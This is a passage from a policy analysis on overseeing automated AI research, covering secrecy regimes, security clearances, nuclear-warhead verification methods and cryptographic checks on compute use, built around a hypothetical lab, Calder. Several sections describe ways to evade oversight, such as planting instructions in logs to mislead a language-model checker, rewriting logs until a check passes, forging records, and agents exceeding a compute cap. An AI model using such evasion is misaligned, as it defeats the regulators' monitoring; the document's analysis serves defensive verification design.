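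Some categories of information are protected but not classified. One is Safeguards Information, which covers how a nuclear plant defends itself, such as its guards' response plans. The plant's owner, often a private company, usually writes this material. Readers must pass a background check, have a need to know, and lock the papers in a secure container, and they can face prosecution for disclosing them.

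| Category | Does it cover a private company's own information? | Use for AI research records |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Only what the government owns, produces, commissions or controls | Could protect the regulator's copy and analysis |
| Restricted Data | Yes, from the moment it exists | Would need a new law that defines dangerous AI methods |
| Patent secrecy order | Yes, after a patent application | Misses methods that companies never patent |
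| Safeguards Information | Yes, if it concerns nuclear security | Would need a new law, but the handling rules could carry over |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | Yes, if the company volunteers it | Poor for enforcement, because the government can't use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent |

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argued for treating AI more like nuclear technology. He is a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, and he would leave low-risk models unregulated. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centres, security-cleared staff and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He relied partly on a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described serious weaknesses in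 the laboratories' defences.

A "born secret" rule for AI would be hard to write. Few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to build a bomb, but AI training methods overlap with ordinary computer science. Since at least 2009, university researchers have published work on the order in which models see training data. A law broad enough to cover Calder's version could make some of that work illegal to discuss, and a law that exempted the work might also exempt Calder's version.

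### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the closest the United States has come to classified oversight of AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and does not create a compulsory licence.

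The executive order classifies the government's test but not the company's research. The secrecy makes sense because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and the questions could reveal what American hackers know. But it also means companies can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which publishes its criteria for sorting models by risk.

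The government would learn little about automated research from the order, which measures hacking ability and ties the review period to a planned release. Calder could therefore use Calder-6 internally for years without offering it for review.

Participating could still expose trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies may face more probing questions about model design and training data.

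### A rulebook that companies had to memorise

The order classified the test and its threshold but not the framework that tells companies how the review works. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

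On 4 August officials took selected companies through the document. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. They could not scan or photograph the document and were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source summarised the document's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

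Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of the contents. The framework covers only closed models, which outsiders can't download. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, took "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If that is right, the framework would restrict internal use for up to a month, which would significantly limit a company that uses its newest model for research. Outsiders can't confirm this reading without the text.

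Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The first release, in September, was 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out. It confirmed the involvement of two White House officials and little else, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

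On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records (60 pages) it had found in response to a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. According to the government's index, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld the seven-page framework partly under Exemption 1, which protects only properly classified information.

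That seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August. Either the remark was imprecise or somebody classified the framework later. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part personally and considers each document separately. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

Another 28 of the records were messages telling AI laboratories which partners could have early access to a model. The government said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, and it withheld the messages on commercial and national security grounds. If officials had properly classified the messages before sending them, the recipients also needed security clearances.

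### The NSA and code-breaking research

The NSA's dealings with laboratories over cryptography go further than the order, because they concern research inside the companies. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened them to "a secret regulatory regime". According to the article, as quoted in interstice's (2026) LessWrong repost, they began when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

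The NSA is considering requiring government clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, and it wants the first look at significant findings. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays this from a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter. Three companies have paused such work. An obvious objection, quoted in the headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), is that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". After a patent dispute in 1978, the NSA sought voluntary reviews of academics' cryptography papers before publication, and open research in the field grew anyway.

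This is the nearest precedent for treating a laboratory's discoveries as state secrets, and so far it seems to rest on the companies' cooperation. It also concerns a subject where a single result could endanger banks and armies. Most records of automated research are less dangerous. Calder's data order, for example, would help a rival train models more cheaply, but it wouldn't let anyone decrypt other people's messages.

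### Who could get a clearance

Some laboratory staff already hold clearances. OpenAI says that its cleared staff work with government personnel on its Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also hired from the CIA to defend itself against foreign spies. Such people know how to guard secrets, but a regulator also needs people who can tell from a log whether an agent was training a new model. The evaluators who can do that, such as METR's staff, entered the laboratories under terms that the companies set and that don't require a government clearance.

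In early 2025 a new top secret clearance took about eight months on average, roughly three times as long as METR's entire eleven-week assessment of Anthropic. Methods that were six months ahead of rivals when an evaluator applied for clearance would probably have lost nearly all their value before the evaluator could read about them.

Many researchers couldn't apply for clearances, which normally go only to American citizens. The research group MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, and 37% in the United States. Many of those who studied abroad have since become Americans, so a first degree is a poor guide to citizenship, but a citizens-only rule would still exclude a large part of the field. If the government classified methods as well as filings, some researchers would lose access to their own work.

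*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) recommends judging the risk that each person poses instead of excluding foreigners as a group. That is easier under a scheme like Safeguards Information, where a legislature can choose its own background check. In June 2026 the government briefly barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a broad nationality rule that the Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute at New York University, called chaotic.

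Security clearance is also difficult to apply to AI agents, which write most of the records at Calder and would be the most efficient readers of them. Nobody can run a background check on a model, so the regulator would need to approve the computers the agents run on and keep those computers off the internet.

### What better protection is worth

Suppose classified handling cut the regulator's yearly risk of losing a full copy of Calder's methods from 5% to 1%. Both figures are invented, like those in the earlier calculation of theft risk.

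| Chance of at least one leak in five years | Leaky Calder (30% a year) | Secure Calder (5% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Regulator with a 5% yearly risk | 87.0% | 40.1% |
| Regulator with a 1% yearly risk | 84.0% | 26.4% |

Classifying disclosures and clearing their readers helps a company with strong security much more than one with weak security, so Arnold's evidence of weak laboratory security is mainly an argument for improving that security first.

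Clearances don't guarantee that the risk of a leak is as low as 1%. Jack Teixeira, an American airman with a top secret clearance, posted classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in 2023. Vetting also creates files that can be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including details of their finances and foreign contacts. Similar files on AI evaluators would help spies choose whom to blackmail or recruit.

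### What classification would hide

The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. But officials apply the rule to themselves, and judges usually defer to them about what would harm national security. If a regulator classified a finding that Calder's agents had exceeded their compute cap, Calder's rivals would not learn how strictly the law was enforced, and its customers would not know to complain. Calder would also need lawyers with security clearances to challenge the finding.

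The cryptography episode has the same problem. According to the article that interstice reposted, the NSA privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, although Executive Order 14409 does not create a power to require licences. The public can't judge whether the NSA was right or whether the companies felt free to refuse.

Secrecy also favours companies that have already been briefed. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish its framework. Their letter argues that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the letter. Semafor had reported in August that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about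 the process, which would weaken a scheme that depends on voluntary participation.

American allies outside the process also have to guess at the rules, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before release, and a broad classification rule could end this testing or require permission for each test.

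Academics might lose access too, though not necessarily. A group of university scientists called JASON has advised the American government on classified questions since 1960. Its members can judge secret evidence, but they can't publish it for colleagues to check, which is the main way academics catch each other's mistakes.

### An open finding with a closed annex

Regulators can vet readers and store files securely while still publishing their conclusions. The staff who examined Huawei's code for Britain held security clearances, and their oversight board still publicly reported that the code contained 70 copies of an encryption library. American nuclear regulators must send Congress both classified and unclassified versions of a yearly report on their mock attacks on power plants.

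Anthropic has worked with security-cleared experts in a similar way. Starting in 2024, specialists at the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons tested a Claude model in a top secret setting. They gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its uncleared staff could read, and the company used the list to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

For the federal review, the journal Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold so that developers know whether to expect a review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests, because they already have security-cleared staff and secure buildings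 and don't depend on money from AI companies. The centres would report whether a model is above the threshold, below it or undetermined, and the NSA's director would make the final decision. The Federation estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year.

A second set of testers could catch mistakes, but under this plan the report would stay classified, so the public would still have to trust the result. A rule on automated research could allow more openness, because a verdict under it contains little worth stealing. Calder's records might be divided like this.

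| Where the information goes | Calder's case | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Public finding | Agents used 23% of research compute, and the cap is 20% | Anyone |
| Protected annex, with rules like those for Safeguards Information | Size and timing of the Calder-7 run, and the kinds of project that broke the cap | Vetted officials, judges and members of Congress |
| Calder's own premises | Code, agent logs and the data order | Vetted reviewers, who take no copies |
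| Classified file | Any code-breaking result, and intelligence about spies targeting Calder | Cleared officials |

Such a division works only if the law specifies which facts must be public. Otherwise officials and the company could agree to move an awkward figure into the annex, which would suit both if the regulator had been slow to notice the breach. The law could require the regulator to publish whether a company complied, how many findings the regulator withheld, and why. Representative Lori Trahan has argued for civilian control of AI oversight for a similar reason. Nolan quotes her as saying that oversight should be somewhere "it can be seen and questioned".

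The annex would also need an expiry date. Under the 2009 order, officials who can't name an earlier date usually classify a document for ten years. Most training methods lose their value within months, so a two-year limit would protect nearly all of Calder's secrets for as long as they were worth stealing. Officials could extend the limit in rare cases if they gave their reasons to someone outside the agency.

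## Could inspectors check AI research as they check nuclear warheads, without seeing inside?

Even someone the government has vetted carefully will remember some of what they read in Calder's files. Arms-control researchers face the same problem with nuclear weapons, and they have spent decades designing inspections that would let an inspector confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design.

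No country has yet used such an inspection to confirm that warheads were dismantled under a treaty. American and Russian agreements dealt with warheads mainly through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A treaty on dismantling warheads would require checking the warheads themselves, because a country could hand over a dummy and keep the real weapon. Inspectors can't open the container to check, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others get the bomb, so they have to protect their designs even from friendly inspectors.

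### Thresholds and fingerprints

Under the attribute method, the host (the country that owns the warhead) and the inspectors agree on properties that a real warhead should have, such as containing more than 2 kg of plutonium. An instrument checks each property. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that a host who knows the thresholds knows which tricks will work. A fake with 2.1 kg of plutonium would pass, and the host could keep whatever else the real weapon contained. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the properties may also be secret, because they have to describe real warheads.

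The template method compares an object's radiation with that of a reference warhead. Cheating is harder because a fake has to match the whole radiation fingerprint, though that fingerprint can be small. A system from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, needs only 16 numbers to identify an item, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020).

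A template is useless if the reference warhead is a fake. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. A country that relies on its missiles to deter attack is unlikely to have armed them with dummies.

### A box with a green light

Both methods usually collect data that the host can't let inspectors see. An information barrier is a device that takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it internally and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

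From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, studied how the agency could monitor plutonium removed from the two countries' weapons programmes. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), this Trilateral Initiative settled on three questions: whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

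Russian scientists, with support from American laboratories, designed a large box that measured gamma rays and neutrons and flashed green for yes or red for no. It shut down if anyone opened it in secure mode. The two governments declared the study complete in 2002, before the box was ready, but the scientists carried on. In June 2009 they demonstrated it at Sarov, Russia, on several kilograms of plutonium, according to Yan and Glaser in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. China's nuclear weapons academy completed a similar system in 2011.

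The Initiative never settled how both sides could trust the box. The host has to be sure that it doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that it doesn't show false results. Each also has to worry that the other tampered with the box while holding it. If the IAEA had supplied the equipment, the United States or Russia would have examined it by undisclosed methods and might have rejected it without giving a reason or even returning it. The IAEA would then have had to check any equipment it got back for tampering. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they could find out whether that was enough.

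Britain and Norway began working on the problem in 2007. Their portable box checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds an agreed threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team tested it on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay, in Scotland, in 2012, and tested an improved analysis on standard samples in 2014. The team wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in low-level code close to the processor's instructions, to learn which version was easier to check. The two governments still called the box a research tool and said several factors would make it hard to use in real inspections.

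Britain and Norway also rehearsed an inspection at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in 2010. The British hosts, citing security, would not describe how they built their containers or hand over plans of the building. The Norwegian inspectors therefore couldn't tell how the building fitted into the dismantling process or whether the hosts could fool a radiation detector there, so a passing reading would have been weak evidence.

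### Detectors that already hold most of the answer

An information barrier collects secret information and then hides it from the inspector. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a method that never collects it. The method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that two objects are the same.

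The inspector fires neutrons at an object and counts how many reach each detector on the far side. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. When a neutron hits a droplet, it can turn into a visible bubble, so the detectors don't need electronics, which could leak information or be rigged. Before the inspection, and out of the inspector's sight, the host exposes each detector to neutrons so that it already contains some bubbles.

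Suppose a detector would count 10,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and a real warhead lets 3,000 through at that position. The host preloads the detector with 7,000. A real warhead then brings the total to about 10,000, which the inspector expected before starting. A fake that lets only 2,400 through leaves the total at 9,400. The standard deviation of a count of 10,000 is about 100 (its square root), so the fake falls six standard deviations short. Chance alone would produce such a gap about once in a billion measurements.

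A dishonest host could preload a detector with 7,600 for the fake. To prevent this, the inspector requires the host to offer two detectors, then decides at random which goes behind the suspect object and which behind the reference warhead.

| Object | Preload | Neutrons let through | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real warhead | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | Match |
| Fake, honest preload | 7,000 | 2,400 | 9,400 | Caught |
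| Fake, rigged preload | 7,600 | 2,400 | 10,000 | Passes |
| Reference warhead, rigged preload | 7,600 | 3,000 | 10,600 | Caught |

The host has a 50% chance of getting the rigged detector behind the fake. If the inspector runs the test five times with new detectors each time, the host's chance of succeeding every time is about 3%.

The preload has to vary randomly, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013). If the host could put in exactly 7,000 bubbles every time, repeated totals would vary only as much as the 3,000 new bubbles do, by about 55 instead of 100, and an inspector could work out the warhead's secret number from that. The protocol protects only a host who follows the rules, because a fake warhead produces totals that reveal something about its shape. This gives the host another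 reason not to cheat.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using blocks of steel and aluminium in place of warheads. They used seven detectors with about 1,200 bubbles in each. A matching object gave the flat result that the theory predicts, and the test clearly rejected three altered patterns. The result was less clear for a fourth, in which one aluminium block replaced a steel one, because a genuine object would give a result at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time. They suggested a stricter test or repeated measurements for changes that small.

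Later experiments used neutrons of particular energies, which different isotopes absorb to different degrees. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) also addressed how to trust the box. A modern chip has millions of parts too small for an X-ray to show, so nobody can rule out a hidden circuit. The researchers built a barrier from about 500 ordinary electronic components, each large enough to examine, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The device distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium by six standard deviations. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam kept the inspector from working out what the object contained.

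The samples were thin plates, much simpler in shape than a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the device against fakes with the right material in the wrong shape, and their checks don't yet cover the detector and its cables.

### A sealed reader for Calder's logs

Calder's archive of agent logs corresponds to the warhead. A sealed log-reader would be a computer at Calder with no network connection. It would read the complete logs and show one light for each of the two rules: the 20% cap on agents' own experiments, and the requirement that humans approve changes to the next large training run.

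Nobody seems to have built such a system, but the warhead work suggests how to. The law would fix the two questions and their thresholds. Calder and the regulator would agree on the program's source code, and each would build the running program from it and compare the results. Britain could not do this with Huawei's software. The regulator would then bring ten identical computers. Calder would take eight apart to look for hidden transmitters, and the inspector would use the other two. If the regulator had tampered with two machines, the chance that the inspector would be left with exactly those two would be 1 in 45. Kowitt and colleagues describe the same arrangement for warhead instruments.

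Once a quarter, with a Calder engineer and an inspector in the room, the computer would first process invented logs with known answers, to show that it could turn red as well as green. It would then process Calder's logs, and Calder would destroy the storage drives in front of the inspector. The inspector would learn the red or green results but not the data order.

Adding up processor hours takes so little computing power that a very simple machine could do it, perhaps one with parts large enough to inspect. But the total wouldn't show whether a researcher just types "continue" every morning. A language model inside the sealed computer could detect this by reading the prompts from all 1,000 of the year's projects, without any person learning what they contained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a related idea, in which both sides trust an AI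 system to check complex properties without disclosing anything else, and cautions that this depends on favourable developments in AI.

A reader that understands prompts would be a language model, which needs modern chips, so it would lose the main advantage of the 500-part barrier. Calder and the regulator would instead have to rely on secure hardware, whose maker vouches for the software running on it.

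A red light shouldn't lead straight to a fine, because the program might have misread something and Calder couldn't defend itself without knowing what triggered the light. It would be fairer to let the regulator send human reviewers to read the relevant files on Calder's premises.

### How much a light can leak

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. Each extra answer can double the number of possibilities an inspector can tell apart, so ten answers can distinguish about 1,000 possibilities and twenty about a million.

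Inspectors therefore can't be free to make up their own questions. If they could choose the threshold, they could ask whether agents used more than 50% of research compute and, if not, whether they used more than 25%, halving the range each time. Seven questions would give the share to the nearest percentage point. They could also ask about all of Calder's projects, then about all but one, and compare the answers to learn whether the omitted project broke the rule.

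| What the reader shows | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| One light | 1 bit |
| Agents' share of compute, to the nearest percentage point | About 7 bits |
| A light for each of 1,000 projects | 1,000 bits |
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | About 3,000 bits |

The last figure assumes that ordinary English can be compressed to roughly one bit per character. A two-sentence description of Calder's data order is about 200 characters long, so it contains about 200 bits. Two lights a quarter give eight bits a year, so a rigged program would need 25 years to leak it.

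The limit protects short secrets less well. Eight bits are enough to identify one entry in a list of 256, so a dishonest regulator with a list of promising research directions could learn which one Calder had chosen. Even a single honest answer can reveal something valuable if the question is badly chosen. The answer to "Did most of this year's savings come from data ordering?" is only one bit, but a rival would pay well for it.

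A good inspection question has an answer that everyone expects, because an expected answer reveals little. If Calder complies 99% of the time and both sides know it, a light reveals only about 0.08 bits on average. The warhead protocol goes further, since the inspector could predict an honest host's result in advance.

Calder also has some protection against a rigged program, because it can calculate its own compute share and would know something was wrong if the light didn't match. It can't check a light that depends on a language model's judgement in this way. The program's running time could also reveal information, so the lights should come on at a fixed hour.

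With these precautions, the reader would reveal far less than a human reviewer could carry away.

### Research has no reference warhead

The template method, which compares a warhead with a known genuine one, is the stronger way to check warheads, but it has no obvious counterpart for AI research. It relies on the fact that copies of a warhead should be nearly identical. Laboratories that obey the law may have little in common, and one laboratory may work quite differently from one year to the next, so a regulator can't keep a sample of lawful research and compare everything else with it.

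The remaining option is the attribute method, which uses published thresholds. If one of them limited how long agents may run unsteered, for example, Calder would know exactly how often someone had to type "continue" to stay within the limit.

The idea of taking a warhead from a deployed missile is still useful because it helps inspectors decide which evidence to trust. Calder could not falsify some of its records, such as the software that assigns processors to jobs and the code that starts a real training run, without disrupting its own research. An inspector who arrives unannounced and copies these records straight into the reader has better evidence than one who accepts a file that Calder prepared for the inspection.

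### Anyone can edit a log

Plutonium gives off characteristic gamma rays that its owner can't change by editing a file. Calder's logs are files, so the sealed reader would process a forged log correctly and show a green light.

Arms-control specialists face a version of this difficulty, which they call the initialization problem. They need to be sure that an object entering the inspection system is what its owner says it is. Norway and the United Kingdom discussed the problem with thirteen other countries in 2011 without finding an answer. Inspectors can partly make up for it by watching an object continuously from the moment they identify it. Calder could do something similar by sending the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log afterwards. The regulator could then detect if Calder rewrote March's records in June,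 but not if the company or its agents had recorded false entries in March.

The log-reader also sees only the work that Calder logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of large-scale AI work into confirming that declared work is what the developer claims and confirming that no undeclared work exists. A log-reader can do much of the first task, but the second still requires counting all of Calder's chips.

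### The meaning of the question changes

A definition of autonomous research may be outdated within a year, whereas a sensible 1996 threshold for weapons-grade plutonium would still be sensible today. Suppose Calder gives each team leader an assistant that drafts instructions for the other agents, and the leaders approve the drafts with a click. The log would then contain thousands of instructions labeled as human that no human wrote. Last year's program would count them all as human direction, and agents' recorded share of compute might fall even as their real role grew.

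The regulator could update the program, but both sides would then have to agree on the new definition and repeat their checks, and Calder could delay the process. Kowitt and colleagues accept a similar drawback in their analog barrier, where changing the measurement means physically adjusting the circuit. They can accept it because isotopes don't change. A law on AI research could reduce the delay by letting the regulator set definitions each year after consulting the companies.

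A more basic problem is that a rule can be easy to check and still fail to achieve its purpose. Baker and colleagues treat writing technical rules that achieve a policy goal as a separate, unsolved problem. For example, a rule keeping AI agents below 20% of compute wouldn't prevent a feedback loop if the remaining 80% went to people carrying out the agents' suggestions.

### Fooling a language model

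Unlike a neutron detector, a program that judges text can be misled by what the company under inspection writes. Calder could phrase its agents' proposals to look like replies to human requests, or plant a sentence in a log that the language model might take as an instruction to classify the project as permitted. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to deceive a checker as an open research problem.

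Calder would do this much better with a copy of the program, because its agents could rewrite a log thousands of times until the light turned green. It would have a copy under the simple design above, in which it inspects the source code to make sure that nothing leaks.

If the machine can show only two lights a quarter, Calder knows the most information it can lose, whatever the program does inside. So Calder could let the regulator load a language model that Calder had never examined and replace it every quarter. Calder would have to accept a small risk of a rigged answer, but the right to a human review after a red light would protect it from a false accusation. Because the machine stands in Calder's building, the regulator would also need hardware that stops Calder from copying the model.

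Honest mistakes are also harder to correct than in warhead inspections. An inspector who gets an odd detector count can measure again, with different random noise, but a program that misreads a log will usually misread it the same way the second time. If each light has a 1% chance of turning red by mistake, Calder would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm over the 40 lights it would see in five years. Running several models from different developers would help, although they might make the same mistakes.

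The regulator could estimate how many violations the reader misses by having human reviewers open a random sample of the projects the reader passed. If they opened 100 and found no violations, the regulator could be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of the passed projects contained violations. If the reader passed 1,000 projects in a year, up to 30 of them could still contain violations.

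## Can hardware and cryptography show how compute was used without revealing the work?

A sealed log-reader can't detect a forged log, so a regulator needs some reason to believe Calder's records before checking them. Cryptographers and chip designers have proposed several ways to tie a record to what the machines did while keeping the work hidden. The method that needs the least computation already protects billions of website certificates. Applying the strictest method to a whole frontier training run would take a larger number of advanced chips than the world has.

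### Fingerprints filed in advance

A commitment is a digital fingerprint, like the one Calder could file for each day's log. A hash function produces it by turning a file of any size into a short code. Nobody has a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find a second file with the same code. Calder could commit to its training code and every saved copy of Calder-7 in the same way and keep the files itself, so a thief who broke into the regulator's systems would find only meaningless characters.

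Hashing alone doesn't hide short, predictable facts. If Calder committed to the sentence "agents used 23% of compute", the regulator could hash the same sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which code matched. Calder can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and revealing the number only during an inspection.

An inspector may want to check one entry without seeing the rest of the log. Calder can allow this with a Merkle tree, which it builds by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting codes in pairs, and so on until one code remains. To show that an entry belongs to the log, Calder hands over the entry and one code from each level of the tree. *Right to History* (2026) cites work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. Calder's 5,000 agents would produce that many events in eleven days if each recorded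 one a minute. Certificate Transparency also uses Merkle trees in its public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

Commitments therefore take few resources and are ready to use. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists facts about a training run that a company can hash, sign and attach to the finished model, including the versions of its data and code, its settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that signs such records automatically, though so far only for models that handle tables and images.

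A commitment still can't show that a file was true or complete when the commitment was made. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that no signature or hash can reveal an event that nobody recorded. The remedy is a second record, kept by a system that the agents don't control and that every relevant action must pass through. At Calder, that system could be the software that assigns processors to jobs. If its record includes a job missing from the agent log, the log is incomplete.

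### Re-running a random sample

Training consists of many small steps, so an inspector can check a run in pieces. Calder would divide the run into segments and save a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume training, at the start and end of each one. It would commit to all the checkpoints and the data used between them. The regulator would choose segments at random only after Calder had made these commitments. For each chosen segment, a checker would load the first checkpoint, repeat the steps on the same data and compare the result with the second checkpoint.

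*OVIG* (2026) describes one scheme in which the company commits its evidence before anyone draws the random numbers that select which segments to check. A company that knew the selection in advance could do only those segments honestly.

Two honest runs of the same segment differ slightly because chips round numbers differently, so the checker must allow some tolerance. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested how well this works on 2,700 training runs. Some were honest, and in others the researchers had tampered with the training, mislabelled the data or fabricated the results. A statistical test of the training records missed fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics, but re-running random segments caught them. The whole system wrongly rejected 0 to 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model.

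Each spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mostly because the checker also trained its own model for comparison. No regulator could afford that for a frontier model, so it would have to rely on the spot-checks alone. The models in the experiment had at most 500,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), and frontier models have at least tens of thousands of times as many. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work showing that a cheater can construct records that pass an earlier version of this check using less compute than honest training.

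A regulator needs surprisingly few spot-checks. Suppose 1% of the segments Calder declares are false. A random segment is genuine with probability 0.99, so 300 random segments are all genuine with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which gives the regulator about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. The total number of segments hardly affects this, as long as it is much larger than 300. The last column of the table assumes that Calder divides its run into 30,000 segments.

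| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 299 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |

If Calder-7 takes 100,000 chips 60 days to train, each segment lasts about three minutes. Repeating 300 segments would take 1,000 chips 60 days.

The 95% figure depends on a re-run always exposing a false segment. If re-runs exposed only 80% of false segments, the chance of catching Calder would fall to 91%. False alarms could be more troublesome. If an honest segment had a 0.1% chance of failing the comparison, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. The regulator would need to agree with Calder in advance on how to recheck a failed segment before making any accusation.

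A developer can also hide a lot of work by misreporting a small share of its compute. One per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations is 10²⁴, far more than Calder's agent would have needed to test its new data order.

Whoever repeats a segment needs the code, the data and the model, the secrets Calder most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues propose a small data centre that both sides secure. The regulator would supply and operate the machines, while Calder would control the space around them, block radio signals, limit what data could leave and search people on their way out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" for rival states. Setting it up should be easier for a regulator and a company under the same courts, since Calder could sue if the regulator's staff stole anything.

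### Work that nobody declared

If Calder ran an undeclared project on 5,000 chips, all 300 spot-checks could still pass. Re-running declared work answers only the first of Baker and colleagues' four verification questions: whether the company did the work it declared, whether that work obeys the rules, whether its known data centres did anything else, and whether it has data centres that nobody knows about.

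To answer the third question, an inspector can compare a register of jobs with the hours the chips could have run, as in the earlier check of Calder's totals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes re-running some of the registered jobs. Inspectors would also need to do their own count of the chips, since a company could hide jobs by running them on chips it didn't report.

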